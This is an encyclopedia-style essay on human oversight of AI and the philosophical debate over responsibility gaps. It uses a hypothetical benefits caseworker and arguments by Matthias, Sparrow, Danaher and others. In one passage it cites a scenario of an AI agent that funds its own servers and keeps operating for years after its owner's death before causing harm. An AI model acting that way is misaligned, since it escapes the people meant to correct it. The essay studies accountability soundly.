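# Human oversight and responsibility for decisions made with AI

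## What responsibility and human oversight mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an AI system in use and has the power to correct, override or stop it. Banks use AI to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, welfare agencies to check claims and armed forces to pick targets. The organisation using the system usually names an overseer, and some laws now require this.

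When a decision turns out badly, people disagree about who is responsible for it. Some blame the overseer, others the company that built the AI system or the manager who bought it. Some philosophers think that nobody may be responsible. They call this a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for someone to bear responsibility but no one meets the conditions for bearing it. People disagree partly because they use "responsibility" in different senses. Philosophers and lawyers have long known that the word has several meanings, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) complained in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that writers on AI seldom say which one they mean.

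### The senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* retells it. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers, but he got drunk and the ship sank. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court found him responsible for the lives and property lost. Hart adds that he is also morally responsible for many deaths. The story is easy to follow, even though the word changes meaning in almost every sentence.

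A storm can be responsible for an accident only in the causal sense. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a generous test for causes, which counts any necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. One accident can then have many causes, including a machine or the weather. But causing harm is not enough to deserve blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that she deserves blame. People confuse causing harm with being to blame for it so readily that NHS England advised investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether, as Porter and colleagues report.

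The captain was responsible for his passengers because of his post. An overseer takes on the same role-based responsibility as soon as she is appointed, because she now has duties, but she does not necessarily deserve blame whenever the system fails. Porter and colleagues call it scapegoating to punish a role-holder who does not meet the other conditions. Much of the dispute about human oversight is about whether holding the role makes an overseer deserve blame.

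A person is morally responsible for something they did or failed to do if it is fitting to praise them, blame them or demand their reasons for it. It can be fair to demand reasons from someone even when it would be unfair to blame them. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on the philosophy of criminal law, illustrates this with a man who drives into his neighbour's parked car. The neighbour should not blame him yet, but she can expect an explanation and criticise him if he walks off without giving one. He may have swerved to miss a child, which would justify what he did, or his steering may have failed even though he looks after his car, which would excuse him. Either explanation would avert blame, but by giving it he still accepts that he has to answer for the damage. If he swerved to miss a snail, the neighbour may well blame him. If an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious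 at the wheel, he would have nothing to answer for, because he would not have acted at all.

A person is answerable for an outcome when others can legitimately demand that she explain and justify it, whether or not she is to blame. Even someone who takes another person's umbrella, honestly thinking it is her own, owes the owner an answer. With AI, a person may be answerable but unable to give an answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because she reached it with a system she cannot explain.

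Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing the code of a benefit system would not be enough, because no particular body would be obliged to examine it. Bovens writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen often cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. For decisions made with AI, accountability therefore means that an identified person or body must explain a decision, face judgment on it and correct it if it is wrong.

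Moral philosophers also use "accountability" in a less institutional sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gary Watson holds that to be accountable is to be open to moral demands and to adverse treatment for failing to meet them. He contrasts this with attributability, where an act reveals something about the person's values. Translation can blur the distinction further because, as Bovens points out, French, German and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability".

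Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to bear a penalty. It only partly overlaps with blame. In English criminal law, a guest who carelessly breaks a vase is to blame but does not commit criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness. Yet a person can commit the offence of polluting controlled water without knowing it or having any reasonable chance of knowing it, which *Legal and Moral Responsibility* condemns as unjust. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, which takes a middle course, the prosecution need only prove that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, but she escapes conviction if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. In effect, she must account for her conduct before anyone has shown that she was at fault, much as people must in ordinary life.

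### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually give two conditions for blame, control and knowledge, and both go back to book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle wrote that praise and blame belong to voluntary acts, and that compulsion or ignorance makes an act involuntary. A man carried off by the wind is compelled, because he contributes nothing to his own movement. A man who fires a catapult when he only means to show how it works acts in ignorance, because he does not know what he is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads these passages as a control condition and an epistemic condition, though one of its notes records that not every scholar agrees that Aristotle had the modern idea of moral responsibility in mind.

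A guest can break a vase without being to blame for it. A running child might knock her into it, in which case she has no control over the collision. Or the owner might have just put the vase behind a door, in which case she has no way of knowing that opening the door will break it.

These excuses cover less than they seem to. Pressure is not the same as compulsion. Aristotle thought that sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm act more voluntarily than not, because the movement begins in them, and that we should judge the act by what they gained for the loss. He allowed pardon for pressure that no human being could withstand. A quota at work is more like the storm than like a wind that carries someone away, because the worker still acts. Ignorance is no excuse when the person could have taken the trouble to know. Aristotle reports that lawmakers doubled the penalty for drunken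 offenders because they could have avoided getting drunk. Blame can thus rest on something a person did or failed to do earlier. A driver whose steering fails may have had no control at the moment of the crash and still deserve blame for never having checked the car.

Modern writers have tried to say what kind of control responsibility requires. One old answer is that the person could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued against it in 1969 with a story in which Black wants Jones to do something and will interfere with Jones's thinking if he wavers. Jones does it of his own accord, so Black never steps in. Jones seems to have had no alternative, yet he looks responsible. Critics ask how Black could be certain what Jones would do. If something already guaranteed Jones's choice, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If nothing guaranteed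 it, he may have had an alternative after all.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza sided with Frankfurt in 1998. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that responsibility requires "guidance control", which means that the process that produces an action must be the person's own and must respond to reasons. A motorist who drives through a red light at an empty crossing meets the second condition if she would have braked for a pedestrian, even though she ignored a good reason to stop. A driver under hypnosis fails it because he would carry on whatever stood in the road. A person's responses to reasons can be imperfect, but they must form a pattern that others can understand. Someone who would brake for one pedestrian but not for two does not grasp how reasons fit together. Some critics prefer to attribute this capacity to the whole person rather than to a process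 inside her. Writers on meaningful human control later extended the idea to systems of people and machines. They ask whether a system's behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons (tracking) and whether some person understands the system well enough to answer for it (tracing).

Philosophers also disagree about how much a person must know to be morally responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists several possible requirements: awareness that one's conduct is wrong all things considered, belief in the features that make it wrong, or just the capacity to become aware of them. The choice matters greatly for an overseer who knows that a system is sometimes wrong but not in which cases. She is blameless for nearly every error she lets through if blame requires awareness, but if the capacity is enough, whether she is to blame depends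 on what she could have found out in the time she had.

### Forms of human involvement

Oversight requires much the same understanding and control as responsibility does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They add that an overseer must understand enough to see when to intervene and have enough control to do so. An employer who withholds either weakens both the safeguard and the case for blaming the overseer.

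A human in the loop must approve each decision, while a human on the loop monitors the system and may intervene. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates both with examples from clinical trials. A researcher in the loop reviews the participants an AI system has selected for a trial. With a human on the loop, the system processes reports of minor side effects itself and refers those it cannot handle to a person. The paper recommends the second arrangement only for low-risk uses, but that restriction is not part of the term's definition. It also describes a human in command, who keeps final authority over the system and its objectives.

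People make many of the important choices before or after an individual decision. Before the system is used, somebody tests it, chooses its task and decides how many people will check its output. Gaube and colleagues describe several layers of oversight after deployment. In one of their settings, a hospital, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient in real time. A system designer watches for drift, a change in the model's performance over time, and retrains the model. A compliance officer who reads patients' reports can also order retraining. The radiologist can help the current patient, while the designer and the compliance officer mostly protect later patients.

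Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. The overseer often works for the deployer. The affected person is the one the decision concerns, and may never meet any of the others. Porter and colleagues follow the standard view that an AI system is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so it can cause harm but cannot bear blame or liability. They count institutions as moral agents, but hold that a company's moral agency reduces to that of its members, a point philosophers dispute.

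### The caseworker's three minutes

In a hypothetical case, a public agency pays a monthly benefit to households without other income. A private firm built a system that compares claimants' files with wage records and recommends stopping the benefit when it finds earnings. No payment stops until a caseworker approves, so she is in the loop. She must approve or reject 160 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which gives her three minutes for each without breaks. Reading a full file takes about twenty minutes.

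One afternoon she approved a recommendation about a couple with two children. A former employer had paid the mother her back wages months after the job ended, and the system treated the payment as a new salary. The family was entitled to the benefit throughout, but lost its income for eleven weeks and fell behind with the rent.

The firm's engineers knew from their tests that the system often made errors when wages were paid late, and they said so in the manual. They could have changed the rule or put a warning on the screen. They never saw the family's file, and they did not know how many cases the agency would give each caseworker.

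The agency's director, who had never heard of the family, bought the system and set the figure of 160. He had the manual but read only its summary, which left out the problem with late wages. He could have lowered the figure, hired more staff, asked the firm for a warning or switched the system off.

A trainer had told the caseworker that the system made mistakes, but she did not know that late wages caused some of them. Her screen showed the recommendation and a score, and she could reject any recommendation with one click. She did not open the file, which contained a letter from the former employer. Opening it would have taken as long as nearly seven cases, and her supervisor asks questions when she completes fewer than 160 cases. The parents knew where the money had come from and could have proved it, but the agency wrote to them only after it had stopped the benefit.

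Everyone at the firm and the agency who contributed to this was a cause of the loss, and so was the late payment. The caseworker's role required her to catch such errors. These facts do not settle who is to blame, who owes the family an explanation, or who must compensate it. They do not even show that the three minutes were decisive. People tend to follow automated recommendations despite contrary evidence (automation bias), so the caseworker might have approved this one even with the letter in front of her.

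### What each kind of evidence can settle

Philosophical argument can establish what follows from a view. If blame requires awareness of the particular error, the caseworker is blameless for this one, and anyone who wants to blame her has to reject that premise or find her at fault for something else. But argument can't establish what she was able to notice in three minutes. Experiments can come closer by measuring how often people in a similar position catch errors and whether more time helps. However, volunteers judging made-up files may perform differently from officials with a quota, and an error rate can't determine how many misses make a person culpable.

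A papal document can settle what the Catholic Church teaches, though how far it binds Catholics depends on the kind of document. Readers outside the Church have only the document's arguments to go by. A statute or a judgment can settle who must pay, or whether the family had a right to a hearing, in one jurisdiction at one time. It does not settle who is to blame, because the law can make a polluter pay for harm the polluter could not have known about.

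Surveys record whom people would blame, but how much this tells us about who is responsible depends on a dispute within philosophy. R. Jay Wallace, who develops an idea of P. F. Strawson's, holds that facts about responsibility depend in some way on our practices of holding one another responsible. If he is right, evidence about those practices has some bearing on the facts. The objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, is that a community's habits of blame might then be beyond criticism, even though a public that always blames the nearest employee may be wrong.

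Finally, case reports use documents and testimony to reconstruct who knew what, and when. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a particular failure of oversight never happens. But it gives little idea of how often that failure happens, because inquiries follow scandals and hardly anyone investigates offices where caseworkers did review the files.

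## The argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

In the benefit case, the engineers knew about the problem with late wages, the director had the manual, and the caseworker could have opened the file, so there are several people to blame. Some philosophers think that a machine that keeps learning after it is sold can harm someone without anyone being to blame. Its maker and its operator may both have taken every reasonable care and still been unable to foresee the harm. Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, made this argument in 2004 and called the result a responsibility gap. An older worry about computers was that too many people contribute to a harm for anyone to work out who is to blame.

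### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. She described four barriers to it, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits for machine learning. Developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies own software without being liable for it. The fourth barrier is "many hands", the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible when many people contribute to an outcome. This problem is common because groups and companies write most software. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that injured and killed patients at six sites.

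The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that accidents involving computers seldom come from a single mistake, so tracing the events back leads in many directions. Bureaucracies had this problem before they had computers, but automation increases the number of parties involved, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate with a partly automated car. One firm builds the car, a second supplies its digital systems, and a third supplies the learning software, which uses data from other people's driving. Public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the driver.

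Many hands and Matthias's gap can occur separately. Suppose one woman designs, builds, sells and operates a lift entirely by herself. She has nobody to hide behind. If the lift learns in use, though, Matthias's argument would still excuse her for what it does. Now suppose that two hundred people write a benefit rule that works exactly as printed. Anyone can predict what the rule will do, yet an inquiry may need months to find out who put in the bad line. Better records would help that inquiry. They would not help with the lift, because nobody ever had the knowledge that the records would need to contain. (Many hands can also leave a real gap, if the inquiry finds only small faults that don't add up to the harm.)

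### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines, whose manuals describe how they behave. An operator who uses a machine as its manual describes accepts responsibility for the results. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as in Matthias's example of a NASA technician who steers a Mars vehicle from Earth during a sandstorm. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician is not at fault, and society bears the cost.

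Matthias then supposes that the vehicle learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to steer around ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It falls into a hole again, but this time no command from the technician sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle steered by data it had collected on Mars.

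Matthias doesn't number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she had control over it.
2. She had control over it only if she could predict what the machine would do.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict what a machine that learns in use will do.
4. So neither of them has control over what it does.
5. So neither of them is to blame for the harm it causes, and nobody else had more control than they did.

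He treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he means the conclusion to cover liability as well as blame.

To support the third premise, Matthias describes how programming has changed. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it, but one who trains a neural network, which stores what it has learned as a mass of numerical weights, can only test it on examples. In reinforcement learning, the system improves by trial and error while in use, so errors are part of the method. Matthias gives the example of lifts in a ninety-storey tower that have to experiment to cope with a week-long conference on one floor. Their maker may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but not that the lifts will never strand an executive for half an hour before an important meeting.

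The argument depends mainly on its second premise. The first is the ordinary control condition, and the third is plausible if "predict" means foreseeing each particular act. But people often know that something will go wrong without knowing when. The maker of lifts that learn by trial and error can foresee that they will sometimes keep people waiting, even if he cannot foresee that this executive will miss this meeting. If that foresight amounts to control, he is not excused. Matthias's argument therefore works only if control requires predicting the particular event. His only defence of this claim is a short argument in a footnote, where he writes that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, and so it does not help with the question of responsibility. He takes his idea of control from Fischer and Ravizza, but their guidance control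 is about whether the process behind an action responds to reasons, not whether anyone can predict what a machine will do.

In another footnote he concedes that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point". It is separate from who is to blame for the half-hour wait, but perhaps still relevant to whether anyone is to blame for anything.

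Matthias considers human oversight for a system that diagnoses lung cancer from images of biopsies. An expert could verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He answers that the system exists for places that have no expert, and that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have one. This answer doesn't fit the benefits agency, which has both a machine and a caseworker. His more general claim fits better. He argues that supervision can be impossible in principle, because the machine works too fast or has information that the overseer lacks, or impossible for economic reasons. An agency that allows three minutes for a file that needs twenty has created the economic obstacle itself, so the lack of supervision there can't excuse everybody.

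Matthias wants new moral and legal ways of dealing with the responsibility gap. He does not conclude that people should give up learning machines, which he thinks most citizens would refuse to do.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) asks who should stand trial when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. In his example, an aircraft directed by an AI system bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and a human who did the same would face charges. Sparrow then considers, in turn, each party who might be held responsible.

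The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers did not foresee or control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate. Officers who fire long-range artillery accept that shells may land off target, and they are responsible for any resulting deaths. Sparrow thinks the same holds for the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

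The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that a machine can be responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and he assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. If we did this to a robot and then learned that another had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the first one and owed it compensation. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this condition. If one did, its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, and there would be little point in sending it in the soldier's place.

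His closest comparison for autonomous weapons is with child soldiers. Commanders don't fully control what the children do, but the children don't understand enough to deserve punishment. He expects the weapons to stay in the same position for the foreseeable future.

Wars already contain deaths for which nobody is responsible, so Sparrow needs a further premise to show that the weapons are wrong. He takes it from the part of just war theory that deals with conduct in war (*jus in bello*). It must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death, as a minimum of respect for the enemy, and the relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. An occasional accident that fails to meet this standard is regrettable, but it is unjust to use a weapon that typically makes the standard impossible to meet. An army could declare the commander responsible, but it would then risk punishing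 him for something he could not control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

His argument rests more on autonomy than on unpredictability. He points out that a smart weapon may be more reliable than an artillery shell, so unpredictability cannot be what sets it apart. In his view, an autonomous agent is the source of its own actions and acts for its own ends, and nobody else can be responsible for what it does. He leaves open whether any weapon will be autonomous in this sense, and if none is, a commander cannot use the argument to deny responsibility.

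Sparrow grants that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he doubts the requirement would last. Air combat may soon move too fast for a person to decide, and an enemy can jam the link to the overseer. Once one country drops the requirement, others will have a strong incentive to follow. Part of the problem also remains even when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may fire at an icon because a computer has marked it as hostile, and Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the computer was wrong. The caseworker also relied on a computer's classification, but she could check it against a file, whereas the pilot may have no way to check.

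### The wish to punish someone

An injured person may want both compensation and the punishment of someone who deserves it. John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that robots make the desire for punishment harder to satisfy than the desire for compensation. The law can arrange compensation without finding anyone at fault, for example through strict liability or an insurance fund, but no one deserves punishment without being at fault.

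Danaher cites psychological experiments and anthropological evidence that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer and want the punishment to fit the blame. As robots do more without human control, they will cause more harm, but they lack the mental capacities that blame requires. Their makers will often not deserve punishment either, because on the standard Danaher adopts they must have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent about it. When a large team makes a robot, each member also bears only a small share of whatever blame remains. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, and Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

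Danaher agrees that a strict believer in retribution might not see a problem, since no one who deserves punishment is escaping it, but he worries about what people will do with their unsatisfied wish to punish someone. They may find a scapegoat, and companies may encourage them by building robots that look human enough to attract the blame. Courts may stretch the rules on when one person is responsible for what others do. Danaher recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed for war crimes his troops committed, although he had allegedly lost contact with them and did not know about the crimes. If courts punish nobody, people may lose respect for the law and turn to vigilantism. On the other hand, people may become more willing to listen to opponents of retribution.

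This argument is easier to test against evidence than the other two. If people lose interest in punishment once they learn that a machine caused the harm, the gap is smaller. At the benefits agency, the easiest scapegoat would be the caseworker, because she clicked the button.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias identified only one of at least four responsibility gaps. They also dispute that learning is the sole cause. Complicated organisations, commercial secrecy and outsourcing can all produce gaps, even when the system does not learn. The benefit case is a good example for examining all four gaps.

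Matthias had in mind a culpability gap, in which something goes badly wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The benefit case probably does not contain one. The error was foreseeable because the engineers had already found it, and the director could have read the manual before he settled on 160 cases a day. But suppose the system had kept learning and picked up its mistake about late wages only last week. Suppose also that the director had allowed half an hour for each case, and that the former employer's letter had not yet reached the file. The family would still lose eleven weeks of income, but it would be hard to name anyone who did wrong.

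Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" to mean much the same as answerability, and a gap in it arises when the people who use a system cannot make sense of what it did. If the mother asks why her payments stopped, the caseworker can only tell her that the system recommended it. The caseworker would have the same difficulty even if the recommendation had been correct. If a line on her screen mentioned a new salary, she could answer the mother, but that would not settle whether she was to blame for not opening the file.

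Public accountability is accountability in Bovens's sense, applied to officials. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research into how computers have moved much of the discretion in public agencies from case managers, who dealt with citizens directly, to data analysts and the programmers who turn legislation into software. The public seldom sees what these analysts and programmers do, and they often work for private companies. A parliamentary committee could question the director about the family's case, but the engineers wrote the rule that misread the mother's back pay, and they may not have to answer to the committee. If the committee obtained the manual, it could learn exactly what had happened, even though the caseworker still could not explain it.

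The fourth gap, in active responsibility, concerns duties to prevent harm. Some people do not realise that they have such duties, and others know but lack the ability or the motivation to act on them. The director may believe that his job is to get through the claims and that the firm is responsible for errors. The caseworker may know that she should open more files but give in to pressure from her supervisor. This gap exists even when every recommendation is right and no family loses money.

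A failure of active responsibility fits awkwardly with the other gaps, because a director who neglects his duties may well meet the conditions for blame. His neglect can therefore provide someone to blame where there would otherwise be a culpability gap. This is what happens in the original story. In the altered story, where the system learned its mistake last week and everyone took proper care, there is a culpability gap even though no one failed in their active responsibility.

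### Generative systems and AI agents

In a 2023 interview for The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, Matthias said that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss" as people brought more unpredictable AI into their lives. He rejected leaving tragic choices to an algorithm, which he thought worse than rolling dice, because dice are at least random while somebody's values are hidden in an AI system. But he also said that AI is "not our main problem", and complained about Apple's tax dispute and chemical companies that resist regulation. His complaint in these cases is that the powerful escape the consequences of what they do, which is not a gap in his original sense, because a company knows how it arranges its taxes.

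Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, apply the idea to software built on generative models. They adopt the concept of a "proxy gap", which arises when a system acts for a user who neither understands how it produces its output nor fully controls it. They argue that at least one person must keep both decisive control and an informed understanding, and they propose a method for writing this into a system's requirements. They tried the method mainly on students and assessed the quality of the resulting documents. They take the idea of responsibility gaps from earlier writers and give no evidence on how often such gaps occur.

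Extending Matthias's argument to language models also changes the reason for the responsibility gap. His Mars vehicle is unpredictable because it keeps learning while it operates. A language model may have stopped learning before its release and still surprise its makers, because users can ask it almost anything. Anyone who applies the argument to such a model has to base it on the model's opacity and the range of its uses instead of on learning during use.

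An article on AIhub, a website about AI, discusses the problem of many hands and the moral crumple zone, Elish's term for the position of someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. It adds that these people also prevent most failures by quietly correcting problems, and that the AI system gets the credit. If so, an overseer may look unnecessary until something goes wrong.

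AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps without approval of each one, raise a different difficulty. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, and it keeps running for years before causing harm. If developers around the world contributed to its code, tracing the harm to any one of them may be impossible. Whether anyone could have predicted the harm hardly matters here, because even an owner who foresaw it could not be held to account after his death.

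Leibo and colleagues compare the agent to a ship whose owner the court cannot reach. Under maritime law, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim, and they suggest that courts could likewise seize an agent's funds. The victim would get some money, but Sparrow would not count the seizure as punishment unless the agent suffered. Leibo and colleagues do not require the agent to suffer or even be conscious, because they regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately for practical purposes.

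## Arguments that someone can still be held responsible

Matthias and Sparrow argue that nobody controls what an autonomous machine does, so nobody is to blame for the harm it causes. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts the replies into those that doubt this responsibility gap exists, those that accept it without much concern, and those that accept it and worry. Philosophers who doubt the gap disagree about who is responsible. Some blame whoever chose to use the machine. Others think many people must answer for the harm even if none of them is to blame, and a few would consider holding the machine itself responsible.

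### Blame for taking a risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, argues that people can be responsible for events they no longer control. It gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not control the car at that moment and did not know that a seizure was coming, but she knew that she might have one, weighed the risk against her wish to drive, and decided to drive. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is in a similar position. He cannot predict which target it will select, but he knows, or should know, that such weapons can kill civilians.

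One argument challenges Matthias's first premise, that a person is to blame for an outcome only if she had control over it. Himmelreich (2019) accepts that responsibility requires some control, but argues that commanders have more of it than people who believe in a responsibility gap think. Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that, on his view, a commander may have no control over a particular harm but still control the risk of it. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer (2017) likewise argue that the ordinary ways of assigning responsibility still work for AI.

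The handbook chapter also uses Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. If a child soldier kills civilians, most people would hold the officer who armed the child responsible. Sparrow could answer that recruiting children is wrong in itself, so the officer is to blame before anyone dies, whereas a commander who deploys a weapon may have done nothing wrong until it picks the wrong target.

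The driver with epilepsy is an easy case because many people will think that she should have stayed at home. If she had gone ten years without a seizure and her doctor had told her that she could drive, she would still have known that there was some risk, but it is hard to see what she would have done wrong. The careful director in the altered benefit case, who allowed half an hour for each file, is in a similar position. He knew that some families would wrongly lose their benefits, as they would in an office without computers. If accepting a known risk is enough for blame, he is to blame for every such error, and anyone who runs a hospital is to blame for the errors made there. But if the risk must also be unreasonable, he is blameless and the gap remains.

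The handbook chapter avoids part of this problem by defining a responsible person as a suitable candidate for punishment, even if others decide not to punish them. It also accepts that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. But wrongly stopping benefits is a foreseeable kind of error, so the careful director would still be a candidate for punishment. That seems too harsh. It seems more plausible that he has to answer for what happened.

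The argument is much stronger against careless deployers, including the director who set the figure of 160. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, warns that the most pressing danger of military AI is that commanders will use it as a pretext to give up responsibility for their own judgment. He notes that they are under pressure to decide faster than adversaries such as China. If Himmelreich is right, a commander cannot excuse himself just by pointing out that the weapon chose the target.

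Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues against such a gap without assuming that anyone took a risk. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarises the argument in two cases. If someone can trace the harm to a responsible human being, there is no gap. If nobody can, no one is a fitting target of blame, so it is a mistake to demand one, and there is still no gap.

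The second half of this argument is incomplete. The family may have good reason to want someone to answer for their eleven weeks without income even if no suitable person exists, just as a patient can need a kidney when there is no donor. Tigard has to show that their demand is mistaken, not only that nobody can meet it.

Oimann and Tollon trace Tigard's confidence to a wider view of responsibility. They place him among the followers of Strawson, who think that our practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible. Such practices can adapt to a new technology. Those who believe in a responsibility gap think instead that a person must have certain capacities, such as control, before anyone may hold her responsible. Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors closely and found no one in the literature who combined Strawson's approach with belief in a gap. If they are right,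 better evidence about AI would not end the disagreement, because much of it is about responsibility in general.

### Gaps that may be harmless or even welcome

Someone who accepts that the altered benefit case contains a gap can still ask why it matters. Peter Königs put this question in 2022 to those who believe in such gaps, and also asked them to say more precisely when gaps occur. Huzeyfe Demirtas argued in 2025 that the gap exists but is not a moral problem, and that older technologies raise the same concern. Matthias's own example supports the point about older technologies, since his NASA technician steers an ordinary vehicle into a hole through nobody's fault. But the problem can still get worse if learning machines make this rare kind of accident common, because society will then have to bear the harm far more often.

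The handbook chapter considers two reasons for holding people responsible and finds that neither makes a responsibility gap a tragedy. The first is to prevent the harm from happening again. If a recruitment system ignores all women's cover letters, a programmer may be able to repair it even if there is nobody to punish. The second is to affirm the victim's dignity, which people can do in other ways, such as by holding a funeral for a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon.

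Both replies leave something out. Programmers repair a system only if someone has the duty and the motive to make them, and fear of blame is one such motive. A funeral honours the soldier, but it does not tell his relatives who decided to use the weapon or why, which Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know. The chapter itself grants that having nobody to hold responsible would sometimes be a problem.

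Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps in tragic choices, where moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. A doctor with two patients, aged 80 and 50, may have the time and equipment to save only one. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that they were not tragic, passing them to someone else, or deciding and living with the distress. Passing the choice to another person only moves the distress. Danaher thinks a machine can make the choice without suffering, so handing it over can be a relief, as long as nobody then insists on tracing responsibility back to a human. He limits this to reliable systems that take account of the moral trade-offs, and he warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral choices themselves.

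The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that anyone can shed responsibility in this way. Danaher illustrates the objection with hospital managers who let a machine decide how much to spend on different treatments. They would be responsible for the result if they had divided the money themselves, and according to the objection, delegating the decision doesn't change that. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can itself be blameless, as it often is when people take a dispute to an arbitrator. He adds that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice. His reply relies mainly on this second answer, but it applies equally to a doctor who decides without a machine. If blaming her is unfair, people could stop blaming her without handing the decision to a machine. Danaher hopes that machines will disrupt a habit of blame and guilt that people have not managed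 to drop by themselves.

An organisation may also hide its responsibility behind a machine, which Rubel, Castro and Pham call agency laundering. Their example is Facebook. After its algorithm helped advertisers target antisemites, the company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility for what had already happened, on the grounds that the system was so complicated. Danaher wants organisations to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it. The decision about the family would not qualify, because they were entitled to the money and so there was a right answer. The director faced something closer to a tragic choice when he divided his staff's time, since more careful checks might have delayed payments to other households, but he made that choice himself.

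### Control instead of blame

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that autonomous machines create no responsibility gap and that the real problem is a lack of control. In their view, some of the harm these machines cause is blameless, and where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They say there is a control gap if a machine exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable.

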